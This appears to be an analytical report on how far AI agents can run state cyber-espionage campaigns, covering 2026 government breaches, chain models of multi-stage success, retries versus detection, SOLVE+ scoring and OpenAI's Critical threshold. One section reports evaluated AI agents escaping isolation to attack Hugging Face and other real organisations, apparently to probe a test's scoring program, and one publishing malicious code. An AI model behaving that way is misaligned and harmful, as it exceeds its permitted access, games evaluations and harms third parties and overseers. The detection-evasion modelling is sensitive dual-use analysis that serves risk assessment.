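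The European Commission detected an attack on its systems on October 22 and confirmed it four days later. Help Net Security's *European Commission confirms AI-generated cyberattack disrupted its systems* (2026) quotes a spokesperson calling it "an AI generated cyber campaign". The spokesperson wouldn't name the tool, but Politico reported that CERT-EU, which handles cybersecurity for EU institutions, had found the attackers using ARTEX. The attack reportedly disrupted payroll, leave requests and medical reimbursements for more than ten days (Martin, 2026, *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*). The Commission itself took services offline as a precaution, so the length of the disruption is a poor measure of how far the attackers got.

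Canada discovered the breach of its export-permit system on November 25 and restored the system three days later. The government had detected unauthorised activity in its networks over several weeks, according to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026). Juno News' *Canadian government besieged by a barrage of cyberattacks* reports that the defence department was also targeted, including a recruitment website. An attack on a recruitment website doesn't imply access to military secrets. The defence minister wouldn't say whether a state was responsible.

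In the UK, Prime Minister Andy Burnham first said that the speed and nature of the November 26 attack indicated the use of AI tools, then said in the same answer that the government was "confirming" it. He didn't explain whether AI had helped human hackers or carried out the attack itself (Martin, 2026, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*). Downing Street kept to the first, weaker wording. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) warns against treating the assessment as a finished forensic finding. Speed alone is weak evidence of AI, because ordinary automated programs are fast too.

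*The American breach* is the most relevant to hardened targets because intelligence agencies guard some of the best-protected networks in the world. But the system the attackers got into needs access to outside websites because it is used to study openly available material. WPXI's *Hackers breach CIA’s unclassified computer system* (2026) reports that classified systems are generally not connected to the internet and that this breach didn't involve classified information. Investigators suspect China but haven't confirmed it, according to The Straits Times' *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026).

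At the Commission, the affected staff systems were also separate from the main document servers, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hunt for European Commission HR systems hackers continues*. Separation may have protected the more valuable systems in both cases, but the attackers may never have tried to reach them, so neither case is a real test of the separation.

None of these governments has published enough to map the attack it suffered onto all seven stages. An intruder evidently gained some access to the Canadian and American systems, but there is no public account of how AI and people divided the later work.

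The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security says that attacks involving AI are "not yet fully autonomous", since people still choose targets, set objectives and oversee the operation. The UK's NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September but said that none of the weaknesses involved were new. It thinks good basic security would prevent nearly everything it has seen (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). AI therefore seems to be mainly a faster and cheaper way to attack poorly protected systems, at least among the attacks these agencies can see.

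### Intrusions that nobody asked for

From July 11 to July 13, 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack.

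People had set up the evaluation but hadn't asked for an attack on a real company. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers. Both isolation and oversight failed. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but OpenAI didn't find that its own agents were probably responsible until July 20, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

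On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models (Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal-only model) had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April. Mythos 5 also published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. In AISI's incident the same month, by contrast, a project's maintainer refused the malicious code.

These cases show that agents can break into working systems that nobody built as a test, which simulated networks had left in doubt. Every attack reached at least initial access. The Hugging Face attack also shows that hundreds of agents can keep up a shared effort for three days without a person directing the attack. A state could give a similar group of agents a deliberate goal and experienced supervisors.

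These attacks are much weaker evidence about the late stages of an intrusion. Three days is too short to show long-term persistence. The Hugging Face attack became public three days after it ended, so it is not an example of successful operational security either. The agents were also looking for information about an evaluation, which is quite different from finding and removing a large, closely guarded file.

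It's hard to tell how well protected the victims were. Hugging Face has to accept models, data and code from the public, which gives an attacker openings that an isolated network doesn't have. Anthropic's count of three breached organisations doesn't show what security controls they had or how many others resisted.

The agents may also behave differently from a hostile operator, since an agent that thinks it is solving a test may stop once it has what the test requires. Intrusions that agents carry out without being asked are therefore useful evidence of what agents can do to a real system, but a poor guide to how a state would use those agents.

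### How an attack becomes public

An AI-run state campaign becomes public only if someone detects it, recognises AI's role, connects it to a state and publishes the findings. Some campaigns drop out at each step, and those run by the most capable attackers are the most likely to do so.

*Detection* is more likely when an attack is noisy. The NCSC considers tools such as ARTEX easy to detect, so attacks using them probably make up a larger share of known AI attacks than of all AI attacks. AI attackers may therefore seem noisy partly because the noisy ones get caught. Many victims also don't know they have been attacked until someone else tells them. In the year to August 2026, the NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks, while its warning service notified 8,500 organisations of suspected compromises, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already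 had’*. The two figures measure different things and may overlap, but they suggest that reported attacks are only part of the total.

The company that hosts the model can most easily recognise that an attacker is using AI, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002. A victim sees only the resulting activity, which may look much like the work of a human team with good software.

Attackers can avoid the companies that host AI models by running a model themselves. Infobae's *Microsoft alertó que hackers de China y Corea del Norte automatizaron ataques* (2026) reports that ARTEX works with almost any language model, including open models and versions stripped of their safeguards, so no single company can see all its activity. Investigators can still recognise ARTEX because it is public and they have studied it. If a state built a private tool and ran its own model, investigators would have no provider records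 to check and no familiar pattern to recognise.

Attributing an attack takes longer than detecting it. Weeks after the Commission found the attack against it, it still hadn't named a culprit. An attack can't count as a known state campaign until a culprit is named, even if a state was responsible.

*Disclosure* depends on the interests of those who know about the attack. The Commission confirmed on November 19 that it had been attacked, four weeks after detecting the attack and only after Politico had broken the story. Its spokesperson argued that protective measures work better out of public view. Intelligence agencies have stronger reasons to stay silent, since a public report can show an attacker what the defenders know. This fits the view of RAND's experts that few state attacks become public.

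Victims, security companies and AI developers also have reasons to overstate AI's role in an attack. A victim looks less careless if it blames a new kind of attack rather than an old flaw that nobody fixed, and reports of AI attacks bring attention to security companies and AI developers. The public record may therefore exaggerate AI's part in ordinary attacks while missing the campaigns where a state used it well.

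### What the lack of reports proves

The lack of public reports is weak evidence that states have not run a small number of AI-run campaigns against hardened targets. As a rough illustration, if defenders detected 30% of such campaigns within the period in question, recognised half of the detected ones as AI-run, attributed half of those to a state, and published reports on half of the attributed ones, 3.75% of the campaigns would become public. These numbers are invented, and the real ones could be much higher or lower.

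If each campaign independently has a 3.75% chance of becoming public, the probability that all *n* stay secret is (1 − 0.0375)^*n*. Suppose someone initially thinks a state is equally likely to have run *n* such campaigns or none. The last column shows the probability they should assign to the *n* campaigns after hearing of none.

| Campaigns, if there were any | Chance that none becomes public | Probability that they happened, given silence |
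|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 49% |
| 5 | 83% | 45% |
| 20 | 47% | 32% |
| 100 | 2% | 2% |

A lack of public reports hardly changes the odds that there have been one or five such campaigns. It would be strong evidence against a hundred, which is about the number of OC4 operations RAND thinks a top cyber nation can run in a year, but only if the campaigns are independent. If a state runs all of them with the same private model and tools, investigators may fail to recognise AI in any of them, and the lack of reports would then be weak evidence against any number of campaigns.

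Timing weakens the evidence further. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, less than 90 days before the latest government disclosures. Mandiant reports that espionage intrusions go undetected for a median of 122 days. Even if a state had obtained an equally capable model on September 3 and broken in that day, defenders might well not have found the intrusion by the time of those disclosures.

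None of this shows that secret AI campaigns exist. States may not have good enough models, or they may avoid using agents on their most valuable targets because one noisy mistake could expose access that took years to build. Salt Typhoon's use of ARTEX would fit that caution, since a group can use AI for the early, replaceable work and keep its best people for the rest.

We would learn more from one detailed investigation than from many months without public reports. The published account would have to include which of the victim's security controls were working, when each stage happened, and which decisions the agents made and which the operators made. The victim of a successful attack has little reason to publish these details, because doing so would help the next attacker.

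## Does success on separate stages predict success of a whole campaign?

Success on separate stages only loosely predicts the success of a whole campaign. Small weaknesses at every step can together ruin a long campaign, but an attacker who can retry unnoticed may succeed even with a mediocre model. A state can also give the hardest steps to people, so its AI doesn't have to be good at everything.

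### The chain model

In the simplest model, an attacker must complete every step of a campaign in sequence. If the outcomes of the steps are independent, the chance of completing the campaign is the product of the steps' success rates. For *n* steps with the same success rate *p*, that is *p*^*n*.

An agent that succeeds 94% of the time at each step finishes a 20-step chain 29% of the time. At 97.5% per step, it finishes 60% of the time. The gain of 3.5 percentage points per step doubles the success rate of the whole chain, though it could be mistaken for noise on a benchmark.

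Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this idea to METR's data on how often AI agents complete tasks of different lengths, measured by how long a person needs for them. Ord found that a constant risk of failure per minute of human work fitted the data about as well as METR's more complicated curve. Under this model each agent has a half-life, so one that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

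Ord didn't know whether the pattern would hold for other kinds of task. A computer could score every task in METR's set, and no other agents interfered with the work. An intruder in a defended network gets no automatic score and has to work against defenders.

The model's prediction also depends on what counts as a step. According to McFadyen and colleagues, the 32 steps of AISI's range The Last Ones form nine milestones. An agent that succeeds at 90% of milestones would finish 39% of its runs, while one that succeeds at 90% of steps would finish 3%. A claim that an agent is "90% reliable" therefore means little unless we know how large each step is.

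### What Irregular's scores imply

On Irregular's short tasks, GPT-6 Astra improved modestly on GPT-5.6 Sol, gaining 6 and 15 percentage points in two areas, and barely improved in Evasion. Irregular reports that the average success rate on CyScenarioBench's multi-stage scenarios rose from 27% to 59%.

The chain model can explain why the scenario score rose so much more. If every scenario had 20 independent steps, Sol's 27% would correspond to a 93.7% success rate at each step, and Astra's 59% to 97.4%. Astra would only have to fail about 60% less often than Sol at each step, which is plausible given its gains on the short tasks.

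But this isn't strong evidence, because the model fits too easily. Irregular's results don't include the number of steps in each scenario, and other step counts fit just as well. With five steps, for example, the success rates per step would be 77% and 90%.

The averages could also come from a model that nearly always completes some scenarios and nearly always fails others. Astra completed one scenario that no OpenAI model had solved before, so it may have gained new skills as well as making fewer slips.

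Multiplying the published short-task scores predicts scenario scores poorly. The product of the averages in the three areas is 41% for Sol and 52% for Astra, a gain of 11 points, while the actual gain on CyScenarioBench was 32 points. This doesn't refute the chain model, because the short tasks aren't the steps of the scenarios, but it shows that readers can't work out a scenario score from the task scores alone.

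Short tasks also stop being informative as scores approach 100%. A suite of 22 tasks can't reliably distinguish an agent that succeeds 99% of the time from one that succeeds 99.9%. Over 32 independent steps, the first would finish 72% of its runs and the second 97%.

AISI's April 2026 results on The Last Ones allow a rough check of the chain model. Claude Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 runs, which corresponds to a 96.3% chance of success at each step if every step is equally hard. Its failed runs should then have stopped after about 12 steps on average, but they averaged about 18. With only seven failed runs, the difference could be luck, but it suggests that a few hard steps late in the range stopped the model more often than mistakes spread evenly across the steps.

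### Does the risk of failure change during a long task?

Public tests last hours or days, so any claim about a campaign lasting several months is an extrapolation. Its result depends heavily on whether an agent's risk of failure stays constant, falls or rises as the work goes on.

Ord abandoned his assumption of a constant risk in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. The researcher Gus Hamilton had fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data. This curve has an extra parameter, *k*, which is 1 if the risk is constant and below 1 if it falls. Hamilton estimated *k* at about 0.6 for most AI agents and 0.37 for people.

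The difference is large for long tasks. If an agent completes a task half the time, then with a constant risk of failure it would complete a task ten times as long about 0.1% of the time. With *k* at 0.6 it would complete the longer task 6% of the time, and with the human value of *k*, 20%. The simple chain may therefore be far too pessimistic about long campaigns.

However, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that this kind of curve can't reveal how the risk changes within a task. Suppose some tasks are easy and others hard, and the risk is constant within each one. Agents fail the hard tasks quickly, so most of the long tasks they complete are easy. The average risk then appears to fall with length even though it never falls within any task.

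The same effect matters for campaigns. If half of all targets allow 99% success per step and the other half allow 80%, the average is 89.5%. Over 20 steps, the chain model applied to that average predicts 11% success. The true figure would be 41%, with nearly all the successes against the easy targets. An attacker can therefore have a good average success rate over many organisations but almost no chance against a hardened one.

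Zhao's solution is to run the same agent on the same task repeatedly. If it solves some tasks every time and others never, its results vary mainly because the tasks differ. Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling risk for any model in METR's data. An older version of the data is evidence against a constant or falling risk for five leading models, but only under assumptions that can't be checked with that data. In the newer version, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

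The direction is therefore unsettled, and results from a two-day range don't support confident extrapolation to a four-month campaign. Zhao says settling the question would take experiments that observe the same task at several lengths. For intrusions, that could mean one simulated company with a short, a medium and a long route to the same data.

### Retries and the chance of detection

The basic chain allows one attempt per step, but agents often fail and try again. In Mamun and colleagues' tests of lateral movement, one preparatory task took four attempts and another took nine. On a monitored network, any of those failures might expose the intruder.

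A small extension of the chain model includes this risk. Suppose each attempt at a step succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, defenders detect it with probability *d* and end the campaign. Otherwise the attacker tries again from the same position. Let *q* be the probability of eventually getting through the step. Then:

*q* = *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*q*

The first term covers immediate success, and the second covers an undetected failure followed by another try. Solving for *q* gives:

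*q* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*)

The table applies this formula to a chain of 32 steps, the number in The Last Ones. The probabilities are illustrative, and none comes from a real network.

| Success per attempt | No detection | 1% of failures detected | 10% of failures detected | Every failure detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 73% | 5% | About 1 in 4 billion |
| 75% | 100% | 90% | 35% | 0.01% |
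| 90% | 100% | 97% | 70% | 3% |

An agent that fails half its attempts would always finish on a range with no detection, because it could keep retrying. If defenders caught one in ten of its failures, the same agent would finish about one campaign in 20. An agent with a perfect score on an undefended range could therefore get almost any result on a defended one.

Reliability and stealth can partly substitute for each other in this model. An agent with a 50% success rate averages one failure per success, while an agent with a 90% success rate averages one failure per nine successes, which gives defenders far fewer chances to notice it. If each failure has a 10% chance of being detected, that improvement alone raises the chance of finishing from 5% to 70%. A newer AI model could therefore be harder to catch even if, like Astra on Irregular's Evasion tasks, it hasn't become better at hiding.

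The model makes several assumptions that rarely hold exactly:

- Every attempt has the same chance of success, however many have failed before.
- The attacker can retry forever.
- Defenders notice only failures, never successful steps.
- Detection ends the campaign at once.

Assuming that every attempt has the same chance of success favors the attacker most, because failures often share a cause. If an agent lacks the skill for a step, retrying it won't help. One of Mamun and colleagues' agents tried a single task 15 times, used about 260,000 tokens and never succeeded. GPT-5.6 Sol likewise failed every run on Zero Energy, which had no active defenders.

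Assuming that successful steps raise no alerts also favours the attacker. If a successful step can still trigger an alert, each step adds risk, so the chance of finishing falls as the campaign gets longer, even for an agent that never makes a mistake.

Assuming immediate ejection, on the other hand, favours the defenders. A fast attack may succeed before anyone responds, as Storm-0940's did. An ejected state can also return by a new route, with better knowledge of the network.

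An attacker that doesn't care which organisation it breaks into can also try many of them. With a 5% chance at each of 20 similar organisations, it has about a 64% chance of breaking into at least one. A spy who needs one company's data can't spread the risk this way, because repeated attempts warn the same defenders.

### More than one route

A network may offer several routes to the same data, so failure at one step doesn't always end the campaign. Mamun and colleagues saw this in a run where Claude Opus 4.5 wrote its own list of 20 tasks. The model failed to obtain an administrator's credentials, which its plan required, but it found another way to read the protected file. It completed 19 of the 20 tasks and reached its objective, though the run would count as a failure if every step had to succeed.

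Having alternative routes can greatly increase an attacker's chance of success. If an attacker has three independent routes, each with a 29% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 64%. In practice, the routes may not be independent. If all three require control of the same server, one good defence of that server can block them all.

This is partly why results from weakly defended networks don't transfer well to hardened ones. Continuous patching, separate administrator accounts and barriers between parts of a network lower the chance of success at each step. They also leave fewer routes for an agent that recovers from mistakes by finding another way in.

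### How SOLVE+ combines the steps

The chain model treats steps as equally hard unless each has its own success rate. Irregular's SOLVE+ starts from the differences in difficulty between steps. Before any AI system attempts a scenario, the test's builders rate how hard it would be for a person.

Irregular rates six capabilities:

- vulnerability research
- exploit development
- intelligence gathering and reconnaissance
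- operational security
- social engineering
- planning, orchestration and operational diversity, which covers holding the plan together and using a range of tools

The builders rate the first five separately at each step, normally from 0 to 10. For ratings *c*₁ to *c*₅, the score of the step is:

step score = ln(e^*c*₁ + e^*c*₂ + e^*c*₃ + e^*c*₄ + e^*c*₅ − 4)

Subtracting 4 ensures that a step with five zeros scores zero. The same formula then combines the scores of all *n* steps, *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, and the builders add one-fifth of the planning rating:

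scenario score = planning / 5 + ln(e^*s*₁ + … + e^*s*ₙ − (*n* − 1))

The hardest item dominates the score because the exponentials multiply an item's weight by about 2.7 for each extra point of difficulty. In Irregular's example, a step rated 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for operational security scores 3.2. Two capabilities rated 3.0 produce a score of 3.7. Easy steps raise the score, but even many of them may count for less than one hard step.

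Irregular's ten-step APT29 example scores 5.4, in the medium band, which is suitable for an experienced security researcher. The two hardest steps, lateral movement (3.4) and combined data collection and exfiltration (3.0), account for about half of the sum inside the logarithm. The planning rating of 4.2 adds 0.84 points.

SOLVE+ estimates how much skill a scenario demands, while the chain model estimates how often an agent with a given reliability would finish it. A scenario of 20 trivial steps may get a low SOLVE+ score, but an agent with a 6% chance of a fatal mistake at each step will usually fail. A single step far beyond the agent's ability will also stop it, even if it makes no mistakes on the other 19. Evaluators therefore need to report both the hardest step an agent can manage and how reliably it manages easier ones.

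A medium score for an APT29 scenario doesn't mean that the SVR's operations are only moderately difficult. The scenario's attacker doesn't have to get into one chosen organisation, and stealth has a negligible effect on the scores of the two hardest steps. Custom malware was central to the SolarWinds operation, but SOLVE+ has no separate rating for writing malware, which Irregular treats as a mixture of ordinary programming and capabilities it already scores.

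The weight given to planning is also uncertain. Planning can normally add no more than two points, a limit that Irregular calls its current best estimate. Two points may be too few for an AI agent that finds a single exploit easy but struggles to keep track of a ten-step plan.

### Do task scores predict range scores?

*Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (Sanz-Gómez, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on separate security puzzles and small cyber ranges, but only four models have scores on both.

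| Model | Basic puzzles | Harder puzzles | Cyber ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75% | 46% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 28% | 60% |
| alias1 | 67% | 31% | 50% |
| alias0 | 67% | 14% | 30% |

Sonnet 4.5 was clearly the best at puzzles, but GPT-5 did better on the ranges despite scoring lowest on the basic puzzles. Mamun and colleagues cite CAIBench as evidence that performance on isolated tasks does not reliably predict success in a whole operation.

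The conclusion is reasonable, but these four results are weak evidence for it. There were only ten ranges, and GPT-5 beat Sonnet 4.5 by one. The agent set-up also differed between the puzzles and the ranges, so it is harder to attribute the change in ranking to the models. alias0 came last on both the ranges and the harder puzzles, but tied with alias1 on the basic puzzles. Difficult task benchmarks may therefore still be of some use in predicting performance on longer attacks when easy ones no longer are.

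Longer tests weren't always harder. All four models scored higher on the ranges than on the harder puzzles, or almost as high. Three of the ranges were rated for novices. The difficulty of the steps can matter more than their number, which is consistent with the logic of SOLVE+.

CAIBench's main argument is that models know more about hacking than they can put into practice. The model alias1 scored 89% on one exam of security knowledge but solved only 31% of the harder puzzles. In contests where agents had to attack and defend at the same time, CAIBench reports success rates of 20% to 40%, which it describes as a threshold that current AI architectures can't surpass.

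That last claim was too strong. The contests lasted 20 minutes and used 2025 models, and newer models have since completed much longer attacks on simulated networks. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues also work for Alias Robotics, which makes alias0 and alias1, although that commercial interest doesn't explain GPT-5's lead on the ranges. A model can still score high on one kind of test and low on another, but the size of the gap changes with each generation of models.

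### When one stage is enough

The chain model is about whether an AI system could complete a campaign alone, but a state doesn't need it to. An intelligence agency already has people who can choose targets, recruit insiders and supervise an operation, so an AI system that does one stage very well may be useful even if it fails at all the others.

Suppose an AI system succeeds 95% of the time at five of the seven stages and 50% of the time at the other two. If the stages were independent, it would complete 19% of its campaigns working alone. If people took over the two weak stages and succeeded at each 90% of the time, the system's low scores there would no longer affect the result, and the team would complete 63% of its campaigns.

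AI makes the largest difference to a state if it supplies whatever the state lacks most. The Golden Gate Institute's *Attack Chain Analyses*, a study of how AI could affect the number of cyberattacks, offers a way to test this argument. It calls a step rate-limiting if it becomes steeply harder the more often attackers do it, as when criminals run out of companies vulnerable to ransomware. It expects an advance in AI to increase attacks significantly only under three conditions:

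- AI helps with every rate-limiting step.
- No important "thermostatic effect" applies, meaning a reaction such as retaliation that grows with the number of attacks.
- Defenders don't gain as much from the same advance.

The institute's analysis of denial-of-service attacks shows why every rate-limiting step matters. The institute expects AI to help attackers tailor these attacks to particular websites. It expects much less growth in attacks that simply flood a network, because those depend on the supply of easily compromised machines and profitable, unprotected targets, and AI does little to increase either.

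The same logic limits the value of a single milestone. Imagine an agency with enough exploits for 20 campaigns a year, enough operators for 30 and enough analysts for 60. Unlimited exploits would raise the total from 20 to 30, at which point the agency would run out of operators. If it had started with enough exploits for 40 campaigns, unlimited exploits would not raise the total at all.

Google DeepMind estimated that preparing exploits and other malicious code accounts for 36% of an average attack's cost. If AI removed that cost and money were the only limit, the same budget would pay for roughly 1.6 times as many attacks. The gain would probably be smaller for an operation like SolarWinds, with its expensive late stages, or for states that, as Rob Joyce argued, seldom need zero-days.

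An agency may lack a working way into a hardened target that patches quickly, limits administrators' rights and monitors accounts. One new exploit could then make a hopeless campaign feasible. The agency might run no more campaigns than before and still reach organisations it previously had to leave alone.

The Golden Gate Institute's analysis is limited as evidence about states because it predicts the number of attacks, while the main concern for a hardened target is whether one attack can succeed. Its chapter on state-sponsored attacks is marked as not yet published, and the published chapters cover denial of service and targeted phishing. The levels of AI it uses are also rough, starting with models like GPT-4, which are now far behind the best.

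The argument that people can fill the gaps holds only if the stages can be separated. Exploit development is easy to separate. An agency can let an AI system crash software thousands of times on the agency's own computers, where the target can't see the failures, and give its operators only the finished exploit. At this stage, it hardly matters that many agents are noisy and error-prone.

Operational security is much harder to hand over to people, because it applies to everything an intruder does inside the target's network. A human supervisor can't undo an alert that an agent has already set off. People could approve each risky action first, but this would slow the agent down and take up the skilled staff time it was supposed to save.

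Both arguments have merit, and exploitation is the best example of a single milestone that matters. Exploits developed by AI can increase what a state can do, but they are not evidence that AI can run a campaign. The case for lateral movement is weaker until tests measure how many alerts the agent triggers, because an agent that succeeds but triggers many alerts could spoil the stages that people perform well.

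Irregular suggests using SOLVE+ to assess uplift by comparing the difficulty of the steps a model can complete with what its operator could do unaided. An expert-level exploit could greatly extend a novice's abilities but only save time for an agency that already employs people who can write one. The novice would still need to complete the rest of the campaign, while the agency already has people for that. The operator that gains the most skill may therefore not be the one that gains the most successful campaigns.

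### What OpenAI's Critical threshold covers

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide which safeguards a model needs, includes both kinds of capability in one threshold. As OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find zero-days of every severity and build working exploits for them in many hardened, critical real-world systems, without human intervention.
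- It can devise and carry out new, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

A model can receive the same label for meeting either the exploit condition or the end-to-end condition. The exploit condition covers one stage of a campaign, though a very demanding version of it, while the end-to-end condition comes much closer to a whole campaign.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol at High, one level below Critical. In early August 2026, it said it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached Critical, and on September 1 it concluded that Astra met that threshold.

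OpenAI's published evidence supports the exploit condition. The main examples are the browser attack that escaped the sandbox and the operating-system attack that gave an ordinary user full control. OpenAI also says Astra found and used two zero-days during an internal exploit-building test. None of these examples required Astra to choose a way into an organisation, move through its network, avoid a security team and remove data.

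OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains the rating by saying that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and develop new ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems. The explanation doesn't claim that Astra can complete an attack on a hardened organisation when given only a general goal.

Outsiders can't fully verify even the exploit condition, because it requires success in "many" hardened systems and the most detailed public examples cover one browser and one operating system. OpenAI also used private benchmarks and expert assessments, so it may have broader evidence than it published.

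Irregular reached a more limited conclusion after testing the same model. It said Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems because the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets, but that these capabilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Astra also solved none of the hardest FrontierCyber challenges.

This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's rating, because the companies may mean different things by "hardened". A browser with its sandbox on is more hardened than one with it off, but both may be easier targets than Irregular's hardest products. Still, Irregular's result is a good reason to doubt that Astra can reliably defeat the best-protected systems, and it weighs against using the Critical label as evidence for the end-to-end condition.

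CyScenarioBench was the closest of Irregular's tests to that condition, and Astra's 59% was a large improvement. But Irregular deliberately includes misconfigurations, outdated systems and inconsistent security in the simulated companies. These weaknesses make the companies more realistic, but success there doesn't show that an attack would succeed against an organisation that has removed them.

The later Zero Energy test came closer to a whole campaign in one respect, because Astra received a goal but no known route. This strengthens the case that Astra can plan its own way through a network. But the test began inside the network and had no security team, so it doesn't show that Astra can get in or stay hidden.

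An either-or threshold makes sense for deciding when to add safeguards. If OpenAI waited until a model could complete whole campaigns alone, it might leave exploit-building models available to attackers who could do everything else themselves. But because a model can meet the threshold either way, the label alone doesn't show which abilities it has demonstrated. For Astra, the public evidence supports reading "Critical" as a claim about finding and exploiting flaws. Astra has not yet been shown to be able to run a whole campaign against a hardened target.
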